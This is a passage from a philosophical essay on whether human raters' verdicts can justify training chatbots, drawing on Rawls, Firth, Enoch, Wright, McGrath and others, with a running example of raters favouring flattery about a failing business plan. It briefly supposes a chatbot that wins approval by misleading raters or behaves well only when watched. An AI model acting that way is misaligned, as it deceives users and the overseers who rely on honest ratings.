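Rawls had little success to point to in 1951. His paper offers seven principles of justice and illustrates them with freedom of thought. One principle allows interference with a person's claims only when evidence makes it reasonable to expect that those claims will harm the interests of others. The Inquisition justified itself by claiming that heretics caused other people to be damned, but there was no evidence of this, so the Inquisition was unjust. The argument is sensible, but Rawls started from finished principles instead of collected verdicts, and his readers already accepted the conclusion.

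Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes Rawls's 1951 paper as a very ambitious attempt to model moral justification on scientific explanation. Her chapter *Rawls's Instrumentalism* discusses a view of science that corresponds to the stronger reading. People who hold this view start with a conception of scientific truth and regard laboratory procedures as fallible ways of discovering it, so they blame the procedure if a result is wild enough. Someone who thinks of moral verdicts this way can say that judges are fallible detectors of moral facts. But they face the same difficulty as someone who predicts an ideal observer's reactions, since they can check verdicts mostly against other verdicts.

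The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction when he discussed Rawls's later book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Weissbord explains in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, the natural model treats moral intuitions as clues to principles that people discover. The constructive model, which Dworkin prefers, treats them as materials for a theory that people build so that they can act on consistent principles in public life. Weissbord reports the objection that the natural model cannot explain why anyone may revise an intuition to get a better fit. This objection seems hasty, because scientists discard readings when a well-supported theory conflicts with them and they can explain what went wrong. Rawls would like the same kind of explanation when a principle overrides a verdict. Weissbord's objection to the constructive model is more serious. The model relies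 on people sincerely holding their convictions, but sincerity does not show that a conviction is right.

The weaker reading is enough for a developer to license the training, which only has to be justified, and a principle that has survived Rawls's tests gives some justification. A developer who also claims that the system will track moral truth has to defend the capacity that Rawls only assumed.

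### The evidential licence

In paragraph 6.4 Rawls explains that his exposition is a justification stated in reverse. Asked why a chatbot should tell the user that the business plan's costs exceed its sales, a developer following Rawls would first show that this answer follows from a principle, perhaps the one about unwelcome facts, and then that the principle passes the tests. If pressed further, the developer would describe the judges and their conditions, and ask whether anyone would rather trust people who were ignorant or frightened. Finally, the developer would point out that a person can also keep asking for a justification of the rules of scientific evidence.

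Raters' approval of that particular answer is not the justification at any stage. Verdicts support the principle, and the principle supports the answer. The licence therefore needs something between the verdicts and the training, which it did not need in Firth's version:

1. When competent judges agree in their considered judgments, that is a reason, which can be overturned, to accept principles that reproduce those judgments.
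2. These raters are competent judges and their verdicts on the outputs in question are considered judgments, or they come near enough for the verdicts to carry some of the same weight.
3. The standard that the developer trains toward reproduces those verdicts, and no principle with better support counts against it.
4. So there is reason to think that the outputs this standard favours are better, and a developer may train a system toward them as long as that reason stands.

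Line 1 is a claim about reasons for belief, so people who disagree about what "better" means can still accept it. Line 2, like the matching premise in the definitional licence, is a factual claim about particular people, and Rawls's philosophy does not make it true. Line 3 requires that no better-supported consideration counts against the standard. The definitional licence has no equivalent condition, because on Firth's analysis nothing could overturn an ideal observer's reaction. This condition also makes the permission in line 4 provisional, however carefully the developer collected the ratings.

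### Whether choices can show what people ought to choose

Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this to training on ratings. A person who picks output A over output B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim or a wish to conform, or may have misunderstood the options or be trying to influence the system. The recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that more data of this kind cannot solve the problem, because the data show what people chose, not what they ought to choose. Spizzirri adds that assuming a moral framework and using the data to fill in its details only moves the problem to the choice of framework, which is itself a moral commitment disguised as a modelling choice.

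Rawls had answered a general form of this objection in paragraph 6.5. Someone may say that a decision could pass through his whole procedure and still not be justified. Rawls suspects that this person wants the decision deduced from some substantive truth known independently of experience, and replies that this is logically impossible. We should expect only the kind of justification that ordinary beliefs and the rules of inductive logic have. Nobody can deduce from facts about scientists' habits that we ought to trust large trials over small ones, yet people do not conclude that there is no such thing as evidence.

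The reply succeeds against a demand for proof, because the evidential licence was never meant to deduce an "ought" from ratings. It relies on a premise, line 1, that links certain verdicts to reasons, and this premise is stated openly, so people can dispute it. But the reply does not defend ratings that lack such a premise, and Spizzirri is right about those.

His list of possible motives also helps to check Rawls's conditions. Judges should choose strategically less often when they have nothing to gain or lose. Careful inquiry into the facts reduces misunderstanding, and a whim is unlikely to recur in the verdicts of other judges at other times. The conditions do less to guard against conformity, because when a whole society shares a prejudice, as the Greeks did about killing infants, their agreement would count in the verdict's favour under the stability condition.

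Spizzirri grants that if there are objective moral facts, the problem becomes one of estimating them. He then asks how anyone would know that the estimate reflected those facts and not a biased sample of human behaviour. This is the more worrying form of the objection for a reader of Rawls.

### Hare, Singer and Brandt on shared prejudice

Three well-known philosophers pressed this worry after Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*, in which he still checked principles against considered judgments. One of them, R. M. Hare, then Britain's leading moral philosopher, wrote a furious two-part review in 1973. Kuklick relates that Hare had been a prisoner of the Japanese for three and a half years and later said examples of cultural diversity had ended his belief in a universal moral standard known by intuition.

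According to Weissbord, Hare's complaint was that Rawls found readers who shared "a cosy unanimity in their considered judgments" and took this for truth. Checking a theory against what people think can confirm only an anthropological claim about what they think one ought to do, not a claim about what one ought to do. Hare accepted that a moral argument may end in consensus, and that the parties may have to begin by agreeing about facts, interests and logic, but he objected to starting from a consensus on the moral questions themselves.

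In 1974 Peter Singer questioned why anyone should treat common moral judgments as fixed points, since they might come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that some group once needed to survive. He also charged Rawls with relativism, because two societies with different considered judgments could arrive at different theories, each "valid" for its own society. Richard Brandt, who had defended a version of the ideal observer theory two decades earlier, argued that being firmly convinced of a moral belief gives it "a status no better than fiction", and that making such beliefs consistent may only reshuffle prejudices.

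O'Neil (1976), in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, answered Hare and Singer by arguing that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such. He argues that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that every such procedure must appeal to a moral consensus at some point. O'Neil admits that if competent judges in different societies had nothing in common, conflicting sets of judgments might be equally valid. He thinks this is unlikely, and that people could accept the resulting relativism.

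O'Neil is probably right that Hare asks for too much, since a moral argument with no moral starting point would face Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". But O'Neil's reply does little to answer Singer, because people can agree on a prejudice. Rawls's test, which lets principles defeat verdicts, is a better answer. If Singer can show that a verdict survives only because of an abandoned religious taboo, that is the kind of explanation Rawls hoped to find when a principle and a verdict conflict. When Rawls said that causes do not matter, he was discussing only whether principles reproduce the verdicts, so he can still use this information later. Singer's history of morals can then count against particular verdicts without discrediting them all.

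Singer eventually softened his opposition to reflective equilibrium. In *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, Schmidt quotes him saying in 2005 that he has no objection to the method if it is wide enough to allow the rejection of all ordinary moral beliefs, though he doubts that it would then still be distinctive. Schmidt also corrects Singer's earlier assumption that anyone who says coherence helps to justify beliefs must also say that it makes them true. A society's principles could be justified but mistaken, and two societies that reach different principles need not both be right.

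Errors that competent judges all share and that no one has yet explained remain a problem. The same judges would have to accept any principle that might correct these errors, so a prejudice that everyone finds obvious could survive every test. Neither Rawls's procedure nor any other method that depends on human judgment can guarantee against this. O'Neil's tolerance for relativism is also harder for a developer to share. A philosopher can accept that different principles are justified in two societies, but a company that offers one chatbot to both has to decide which principles the chatbot follows or make it behave differently in each.

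### What to do with a 60–40 split

Under Rawls's stability condition, neither the 60 verdicts for the flattering answer about the business plan nor the 40 for the candid one would be considered judgments, even if every rater were fully competent. His example of an unstable verdict is a case in which a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest don't know. He concludes that none of those judgments is a considered judgment, because it seems unreasonable to be confident in a verdict on which competent people disagree. A 60–40 split is less even, but 40 dissenters out of a hundred is far from "by and large" the same verdict.

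The standard method would still train the system toward flattery based on this split, although under Rawls's rule the split would not be evidence for either side.

A majority of 60 raters in a hundred is some evidence of what is right if each rater is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong and they do not all make the same mistakes. But the split itself cannot show that the raters meet these conditions.

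A more serious objection is that the rule might leave almost no evidence. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, reads the condition as requiring agreement among all or nearly all competent judges, across times and cultures. Rawls could not exclude the citizens of ancient Athens, who accepted class distinctions, just because their conclusions are repugnant, since he does not allow competence to be defined by a judge's conclusions. Even today, competent economists disagree about whether the state should provide welfare or leave markets alone. Alican suspects that the procedure justifies little beyond what people widely accept anyway, and suggests that Rawls might offer it as a method for a community of sufficiently like-minded people.

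This is less damaging for a developer than it sounds. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not tell a buyer that a rotten ladder is safe, and training has to get such cases right too. But disputed cases remain, and the system still has to give the user with the business plan some answer.

The judges may also disagree less than it appears. Rawls counts cases as similar only when the relevant facts and the competing interests are similar, and the prompt didn't specify whether the user was about to borrow money. Perhaps the 40 imagined someone signing a loan and many of the 60 imagined a daydreamer with a hobby, in which case they were judging different cases. The developer can check by adding the missing fact to the prompt and asking again. If 95 of the hundred then prefer the candid answer for a user who is about to borrow, that is some evidence that the verdict is stable, though other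 judges would still have to confirm it.

If the raters still disagree once they all have the same facts, Rawls would turn to the principles that the agreed cases support. The principle about unwelcome facts fitted the doctor, the ladder seller and the neighbour, and it favours candour toward a borrower. The developer would put that result to the raters, let them argue about it, and see whether nearly all of them could accept it. If they could, the principle would have passed the test of settling a disputed question, and the developer would have grounds to train toward candour even though 60 raters first chose praise. If they could not, Rawls's procedure would give the developer no grounds for training toward either answer.

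## Deciding which claim the use of real raters can rest on

Suppose the developer adds the missing facts about the loan, the raters talk it over, and nearly all of them then favour the candid answer. A follower of Firth and someone who treats verdicts as evidence could both welcome this result but disagree about why the candid answer is better. The follower of Firth would say it is better because good judges would favour it. The other would say good judges favour it for qualities that already make it better, such as stopping the user from borrowing money that the business can never earn back.

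The classic version of this disagreement comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks the act is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, the philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a dispute about the "order of determination".

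An "if and only if" statement can link a judgment to a fact either because the judgment creates the fact or because it reports the fact accurately. A day is a public holiday if and only if the government declares it one, and a mushroom is poisonous if and only if a perfect mycologist would call it poisonous. The declaration makes the day a holiday, but the mycologist's opinion has no effect on whether the mushroom is poisonous. It therefore makes sense to test how accurately a mycologist identifies poisonous mushrooms, but very little sense to ask whether the government has identified the holidays correctly.

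A developer cannot tell from ratings alone which of these cases the claim "the better output is the one that good judges prefer" resembles. Judges would give the same ratings whether their approval made an answer better or they noticed that it was better. How the developer treats the raters is more informative, because some ordinary precautions make sense on only one of the two views.

### The watch argument

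David Enoch made this point with a watch in "Why Idealize?" (2005), whose argument Sobel summarises in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). A person who wants to know the time can make a watch more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These steps make sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no such reason to charge the battery.

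Enoch criticizes theories that define what is good or right by the responses people would have if they were better informed, calmer or more imaginative. The natural reason to improve a judge is that a better judge is more likely to be correct. Someone who thinks the judge's responses determine what is correct cannot use that reason.

Developers can improve raters by giving applicants trial comparisons, writing instructions that warn against rewarding flattery, and discarding the verdicts of someone who clicked through two hundred pairs in ten minutes. If a response is better simply because most of the pool prefers it, much of this effort has no point. A tired pool's verdicts would be as correct as a rested pool's, and a warning against flattery would change the standard without making anyone more accurate.

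Even if actual raters define what is better, a developer has some reason to screen them. A polling company discards forms that people filled in at random because it wants to know what people really prefer, and a developer could discard careless clicks for the same reason. But that reason covers only errors in recording a preference. It doesn't justify correcting a sincere, attentive rater who is too fond of praise, and a warning about flattery is mainly about such raters.

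The definition in terms of an ideal observer does better. Suppose a railway company defines the official time as whatever its head-office clock shows. Staff then have good reason to correct station clocks that differ from it, but no reason of the same kind to service the head-office clock. Likewise, someone who accepts Firth's definition has good reason to inform raters and remove their stake in the outcome, since this should bring their verdicts closer to the observer's. Enoch asks why the theory takes that observer as the standard instead of people's actual reactions.

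Enoch suspects that theorists begin with actual responses, find the results implausible, and idealise the judge to repair them, which he calls ad hoc. He does not think plausible results justify idealising, because many different theories could be made to fit the same results. Nor does he think it is justified by the fact that people trust their reactions more when they are well informed. He thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that good information helps them detect values that exist independently of them. He concedes that a theorist who openly sets out to revise the ordinary idea of value is in a better position to appeal to ordinary practice.

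### Two replies on behalf of idealised judges

Sobel's reply concerns well-being, or what is good for a particular person, which he takes to depend on that person's informed desires. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might ask the taster to clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is about equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. They are trying to get right what each flavour is like to eat, and they can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win. Sobel argues that desires need the same treatment, because a desire that rests on a false picture of an option is "not actually for the option as it is".

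He adds that someone rigging a theory to give answers chosen in advance would be unlikely to base it on an idealised judge, because it is so hard to know what such a judge would want.

Sobel's argument gives a developer a reason to inform raters that does not presuppose a correct answer. A rater who likes the flattering reply because she missed the flaw in the plan's figures thinks she is reading praise for a workable plan, but the plan doesn't work. If the developer shows her the figures, her next verdict will at least be about the reply she was given.

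But the ice-cream test does not make the taster impartial, and it shouldn't, because the test is about her own taste. Firth's observer and Rawls's judges have to set their own interests aside, and the need for an accurate picture of the options does not explain why. A shareholder in the chatbot company might understand both replies perfectly and still prefer the one that keeps users coming back. Sobel accepts that the example is much less persuasive outside matters of taste. A rater also usually isn't the person who will live with the reply, so when the question is what would be good for the user, Sobel's argument supports asking a well-informed user.

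Sobel did not convince Enoch, who replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Enoch's complaint still seems fair about impartiality, though Sobel answers it well for information.

Another reply compares value with colour. On one common account, lettuce is green because of how it looks to ordinary people in normal light. Its greenness depends on people's responses, but a colour-blind person can still be wrong about it, and everyone has a reason to look at the lettuce in daylight. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, uses this comparison to defend the view that a fact is a reason for someone to act if that person, when rational, would be disposed to act on it. He thinks idealisation serves to separate how things seem from how they are, and argues that an account can do this without supposing that reasons exist independently of people.

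Jurjako's critics doubt that the comparison with colours holds for reasons. Attila Tanyi points out that little of importance changes if colours turn out to depend on observers, whereas reasons that depend on us might lose their authority and so not be reasons at all. Yifan Sun worries that moral reasons in particular would lose their point. Jurjako replies that his account keeps a standard of rationality, and that social creatures like us would mostly still find shared moral rules worth following. He calls this a hunch and knows of no studies that test it. He also says that moral reasons were not his main concern, and he does not expect rational people with different desires to reach the same conclusions. A definition of rightness that applies to everyone would need that agreement, so his account gives Firth only limited support.

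The colour comparison shows that a property can depend on judges even though particular judges get it wrong, so it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the watch argument rules out every definition in terms of judges. It does not help someone who defines rightness by whichever raters a company hires, because lettuce would still be green if the company hired only colour-blind people.

### Describing the judge without moral terms

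Wright devised a test that shows whether moral qualities resemble colours closely enough for this purpose. He starts by writing the claim about colour as a conditional:

If conditions are good, then (x is red if and only if the observer judges that x is red).

He puts the conditions at the front because of cases like that of a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room, which turns green if somebody turns on the light to judge its colour. A chatbot that behaved well only when raters were looking would cause similar trouble. But a claim in this form settles nothing about things that nobody has judged in good conditions, which is a drawback for training because most of the outputs that a reward model scores are of that kind.

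For the observer's judgments to determine what is red, and not just detect it, Wright requires the conditional to pass four tests:

- People can know that it is true by reflecting on what "red" means, without doing any research.
- The good conditions are specific. "Whatever it takes to judge correctly" would make the conditional true of anything.
- The conditions do not presuppose any facts about which things are red.
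- Nothing else explains the match better. People's judgments about whether they are in pain match their pains, for example, but only because people cannot be wrong about this, not because judging creates the pain.

Wright thinks that colour passes. The conditions for judging it are that an attentive observer with normal eyesight looks at a nearby surface in good light, and they don't assume what colour the surface is. He does not think the same of shape. To judge whether something is square, an observer has to look at it from several sides, so it has to keep its shape in the meantime, which presupposes that it already has one. Wright thinks that using several observers at once could avoid this problem, but he finds it decisive that measuring the sides and angles overrides how the thing looks.

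Wright's moral example is the judgment that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. The judge must examine Jones's motives and the consequences he could have foreseen. She must also attend fully, take in everything morally relevant, and make no mistake about logic or non-moral fact. A clear-headed bully might do most of this and see nothing wrong with the remark. Wright therefore adds that the judge must be "morally-suitable", which means accepting the right moral principles or having the right moral sentiments.

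This addition fails two of the tests. It presupposes facts about what is right, which the judgments were meant to determine, and it nearly guarantees a correct verdict, which makes the conditional trivial. Wright concludes that deciding who is fit to judge is "irreducibly, a moral question" and that the comparison with colour is misconceived.

Firth's definition avoids this failure. He described the observer without moral terms, and he did not even need the words "morally relevant" because his observer is omniscient. But it is hard to see how anyone could know, just by understanding the word "wrong", that such observers would condemn every wrong act and no others. Campbell's vindictive observer with a vivid imagination shows what might go wrong. Adding benevolence to the observer's traits would reassure most people. Benevolence is a psychological trait that can be described without moral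 words, so the test does not strictly forbid it. But people would surely choose it over indifference because they already think benevolence is a better way to respond to others, and then Enoch's complaint applies again.

A developer might hope for a looser requirement, on which raters count as morally suitable until something shows otherwise. Wright allows this kind of presumption for intentions. What people sincerely say they intend normally determines what they intend, unless there is evidence that they are deceiving themselves, such as a mismatch between what they say and what they go on to do. For raters, the evidence would have to be something like a majority in favour of hiding the costs from the user. Anyone who saw this as evidence that the raters were unsuitable would already have a view about what is right that did not come from the raters.

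Rawls's rule against defining competence by a judge's verdicts resembles Wright's test but guards against a different mistake. Wright asks whether verdicts could *make* things right, which requires a description of the judge that does not already include the answer. Rawls's rule only protects the value of the judges' agreement as evidence. His demand that judges care equally about everyone's interests would fail Wright's test because it is a moral requirement.

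This is not a serious problem for Rawls, because his procedure uses the judges' verdicts to find out what is right, not to determine it. Someone checking by eye whether a table is square can likewise assume that it keeps its shape while they walk round it. But the judges' agreement provides little evidence against a critic who rejects equal concern for everyone's interests, since Rawls chose the judges partly because they accept it.

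### Five cases

The differences between these positions are easiest to see in particular cases. In the table, "actual raters define it" means that an output is better if most of the raters in the pool prefer it. On a cruder version, an act is right for a person if that person approves of it. A blog post, *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), objects that nobody could then be mistaken, which would make moral progress impossible and reflection pointless. If the majority's preference defines what is better, an individual rater can be mistaken, but the pool as a whole still can't be.

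| Case | Actual raters define it | An ideal observer defines it | Verdicts are evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater misreads the plan and prefers praise | The rater is wrong only if outvoted | The rater is wrong if an ideal observer would prefer candour | The rater may be wrong, and the misreading is a reason to discount the verdict |
| A new pool reverses the majority | The better answer changes | The better answer stays the same, and at most one majority matches it | The better answer stays the same, and the developer has to ask which pool judged more reliably |
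| A system wins approval by misleading raters | The misleading answer is better | It is worse if an observer who knows about the deception would prefer the honest one | The approval loses most of its weight |
| A system is wiser than its raters | Impossible on any question that the majority settles | Possible, if the system predicts the observer's reaction better than the raters do | Possible, and good reasons from the system can overturn the verdicts |
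| Judges never agree | The majority still wins, and a tie leaves no better answer | If ideal observers disagree, neither answer is better | The verdicts support neither answer, though one may still be better |

Chatbot Arena's voters and the raters for Community Alignment differed over validating bad moral claims, so the changed pool is a realistic case. If raters define what is better, a company that switches from one collection to the other changes what its chatbot ought to say to a user who has treated a friend badly. Koons (2003) raises a more general version of this worry in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*. Human emotional responses vary between people and could have been different, so tying moral truth to them threatens to produce relativism. An ideal observer protects the definition against a change of raters, but less obviously against a change in human nature.

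Someone who thinks that raters define what is better will want to discount approval that a system won by misleading them, because the raters would withdraw it if they learned the truth. That is sensible, but it changes the standard from what raters do prefer to what they would prefer if they knew more, which is already a step toward the ideal observer. Sobel's argument justifies the step, since misled raters were not judging the reply as it was.

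On the evidential reading, the deception matters because it explains the raters' approval independently of the answer's quality. A thousand more verdicts obtained through the same deception would add almost no evidence, because they would share the same bias.

A system wiser than its raters is more troublesome in practice. Suppose a chatbot has noticed that a certain kind of encouragement tends to keep people in failing businesses. No rater has thought of this, and the raters mark the chatbot down for being discouraging. If raters define what is better, the chatbot cannot be wiser than they are about this. On the other two positions it can be right, and training would then push it toward the worse answer. The developer also has to tell this system apart from one that is wrong but persuasive. Since the evidential reading allows verdicts to be overturned, the developer can ask the system for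 its reasons, have people check the facts about failing businesses, and see whether the raters change their minds. The raters might still be too stubborn, or too easily led, for this to work.

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, considers the view that moral judgments represent independent facts the way photographs represent a scene. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, one of the cameras was faulty or misused. On this view, then, at least one party to every moral disagreement must have made an error or be unfit to judge, except in cases that are merely vague. Wright thinks this is hard to believe about mercy killing, the moral status of animals or the value of individual freedom. A developer who treats verdicts as evidence need not assume that someone is always at fault. Lasting disagreement among well-informed judges weakens the evidence on a question, whether some of them are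 at fault or the question has no answer.

### Permission that does not depend on being right

Some defences of training on human input do not claim that the people consulted are right. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that people with different moral beliefs need fair principles for AI that they can endorse on reflection, and that finding these does not require finding the true moral theory. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, proposed that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. On views like these, consent or a legitimate procedure justifies the training, much as a court's ruling can bind people who think it mistaken. The justification can therefore hold even if some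 of the raters' verdicts turn out to be wrong. But a developer who relies on consent or authority has to show who consented, to what, and by what procedure, and the ratings do not supply this information. Raters whom a contractor hired to compare outputs have no mandate from users or from the family whose savings the user is about to spend, and 60 clicks out of a hundred do not amount to an agreement.

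### Where a rater can be wrong

Only Firth's definition and the evidential reading allow a whole pool of raters to be wrong. Firth's ideal observer cannot be wrong, whereas on the evidential reading any judge can be, even the best. This difference matters little to a developer who has only real raters, because even on Firth's definition a rating is at most evidence of how the ideal observer would react. Real raters can therefore support the licence only through an evidential claim.

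The watch argument doesn't require the developer to assume that moral facts exist apart from all human judgment. On an account Wright describes, a moral claim is true if people can justify it by the standards of moral argument and the justification survives however much information and reflection they add. He calls such a claim "superassertible". Truth of this kind depends on human standards, but a rater who spends thirty seconds on a prompt can easily miss it, and so can a large pool of such raters. Their verdicts can therefore be evidence of moral truth without defining it.

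A watch is still much easier to check than a rater. When a pond freezes, people come to believe that it is frozen, but the ice also makes goldfish gather near the bottom, walkers slip, and a Celsius thermometer on the surface read zero. Wright can think of no effects of a moral fact that don't depend on somebody recognizing it. So a developer can check a rater's arithmetic against the user's accounts, but can check the moral part of the verdict only against what other people think.

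## Showing that raters' verdicts carry moral information

If we justify training AI on human ratings by treating them as moral evidence, we need to show that, as a matter of fact, these particular raters' verdicts carry some of the weight that competent judges' verdicts would. Showing that the raters are sincere and careful isn't enough, because a sincere and careful verdict can still be worthless as evidence.

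### When an approval is evidence

Suppose a rater approves 70% of the answers that are right and 40% of the answers that are wrong. Dividing one figure by the other gives the likelihood ratio of her approval, 1.75, which means that she is 1.75 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then says:

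odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Suppose a rater approves of 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before she rates it. If she approves, the odds that it is right rise from 1:1 to 1.75:1, a probability of 64%. If she disapproves, the odds fall to 1:2, a probability of 33%.

Another rater approves 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. She approves more right answers than the first rater does, but her ratio is 1, so her approval leaves even odds unchanged. This can happen even if she is honest and reads every answer closely. She may be approving the polite answers, which gives no moral information if right and wrong answers are equally polite.

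The starting odds matter too. If only one answer in ten on a topic is right, the first rater's approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 10% to just 16%.

The usual doubts about raters are that they know too little, have an interest in the outcome, work in haste and disagree with one another. Each is a reason to suspect that the two percentages are close, and Rawls's conditions on judges and judgments are meant to prevent this. The ratio also depends on the kind of question. A rater can be good at spotting dangerous instructions and bad at telling deserved praise from flattery, so a developer needs a separate estimate for each kind.

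To estimate either percentage, though, the developer has to know which answers were right.

### The calibration problem

Scientists solve a similar problem with instruments by calibration, which means checking the instrument against something they already know. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, gives the example of Galileo, whose critics wondered whether the mountains he saw on the moon were artefacts of the telescope. The proper response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and distance. Cummins grants that Rawls's method has the same form as ordinary scientific inference, but argues that nobody can calibrate philosophical intuitions, the verdicts people give on imagined cases, in this way.

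In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe sets out what Cummins requires of an answer key for testing intuitions. It must cover the subject, and it cannot come from the intuitions under test or from any other source that needs checking, such as the intuitions of experts. It also cannot consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because then there would be no point in giving the test. Only a complete theory of the subject meets these requirements, and anyone who had one could stop consulting intuitions. Cummins therefore concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

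The philosopher Sarah McGrath made a related argument about moral experts in 2008. Anyone can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but she wrote that for moral judgment there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". She added that philosophers have studied moral questions thoroughly without reaching agreement. Some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but on her view we can't tell who they are.

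*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) shows that if I have to treat everyone's moral judgment as equally credible, and give the opinions of my equals the same weight as my own, then I should believe whatever a large majority believes. Going by a 2014 Gallup poll of Americans, I would suspend judgment about abortion and become highly confident that human cloning is wrong. Standard reward modelling also counts every rater's verdict the same, but McGrath's argument does little to defend that practice, because equally credible raters could all have a likelihood ratio of 1.

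### Using clear cases

Irikefe replies that perception would also fail Cummins's standard. An ophthalmologist who checks a patient's sight with a letter chart relies on her own sight, and anyone who has checked hers relied on theirs. Galileo's known sizes and distances also came from human sight. Nobody concludes from this that eye tests are worthless, so the standard is too strict.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a looser standard in 2012. On their account, people can trust an instrument across a whole subject if they already know some of the answers and can explain why the instrument should work on the rest. They doubted that philosophers could meet even this standard. They thought everyday moral judgments were trustworthy enough, but nobody had shown that this trust carries over to the strange cases philosophers discuss. Irikefe answers that people use the same competence to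 recognise cruelty in a story as in a neighbour, provided that the story could easily happen in the world as it is, which excludes stories in which a person splits in two.

This reply works better for chatbots than for philosophy, since a bad business plan is a very ordinary case. But Irikefe's evidence for the carry-over is thin. He relies on a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, in which people who were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in imagined dilemmas also judged business misconduct more leniently, such as an executive padding his expense account. The correlation was only 0.25, and it shows that the two sets of judgments are connected but not that either is reliable.

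Cummins's ban on agreed cases also matters less here, because he was asking whether to trust a capacity that everyone shares, while a developer wants to know how well particular people use it. Some raters will fail easy cases because they are rushed, confused or indifferent.

Suppose the developer writes 50 prompts with plainly hopeless business plans and 50 with plainly sound ones, each with one encouraging answer and one critical answer. Raters choose the encouraging answer for 90% of the sound plans and 60% of the hopeless ones. A vote for encouragement is then 1.5 times as likely when the plan is sound, so it raises the probability that the plan is sound from 50% to 60%. A vote for criticism is four times as likely when the plan is hopeless (40% against 10%), so it raises the probability that the plan is hopeless from 50% to 80%. The critical vote is stronger evidence because these raters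 tend to choose encouragement even for hopeless plans.

If the same pool then splits 60–40 for the flattering answer on a new plan, the majority for praise would be evidence against praising the plan, because the pool splits the same way when a plan is hopeless. Nobody could know this without the test. The developer still has to assume that the new plan resembles the test plans, and combining the hundred votes into one estimate raises the question of whether raters make the same mistakes.

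To avoid the circle that Rawls warned against, the developer should include in the answer key only pairs that people judge the same way despite disagreeing about a lot else, and should not cite the screened raters' agreement on those pairs as support for the key.

### Catching errors that are not moral

A developer can identify many bad verdicts without already knowing the right moral answers. McGrath herself accepts that I may trust my judgment over an opponent's if the opponent relies entirely on fallacious arguments. Pressed by Nathan King, she also accepted in 2011 that the abolitionists had good reason to think that slave-trade money had distorted their opponents' judgment. Sherman notes that nobody has independently shown that financial interests make *moral* views less accurate. But they distort other kinds of judgment, which is a strong reason to expect them to distort moral judgment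 too. On the same grounds, a developer can discount the verdict of a rater who misread the plan's figures or who owns shares in a company whose model wrote one of the answers.

Philosophers disagree about how much this achieves. Killoren argues that many defenders of slavery had the same facts as its opponents, did not contradict themselves, and still found slavery acceptable. Sherman thinks this overlooks how much slavery in the American South depended on false beliefs about race. McGrath asks whether there is any current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively argues that there is, citing same-sex marriage and the equality of women.

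Sherman seems right that factual error and self-interest account for more moral disagreement than McGrath first allowed. But some raters who know the facts, have no stake and reason well still care too little about the user's savings. Checks for factual error, self-interest and poor reasoning won't find them.

### Whether credentials help

A developer who doubts ordinary raters might hire people trained in ethics. The developer could test whether this helps by checking whether the trained raters' verdicts change with something irrelevant, such as the order in which they read the cases.

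In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used versions of the trolley problem in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can save the five by diverting the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can save them by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone can save them by pulling a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

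People rated Switch 3.2 on average when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so order alone moved the average from mildly good to mildly bad. Order also changed how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating, from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first.

The philosophers were no less affected than the other academics. Among the 99 philosophy professors specialising in ethics in this comparison, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. The share rose less among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the sample of specialists is small.

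Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

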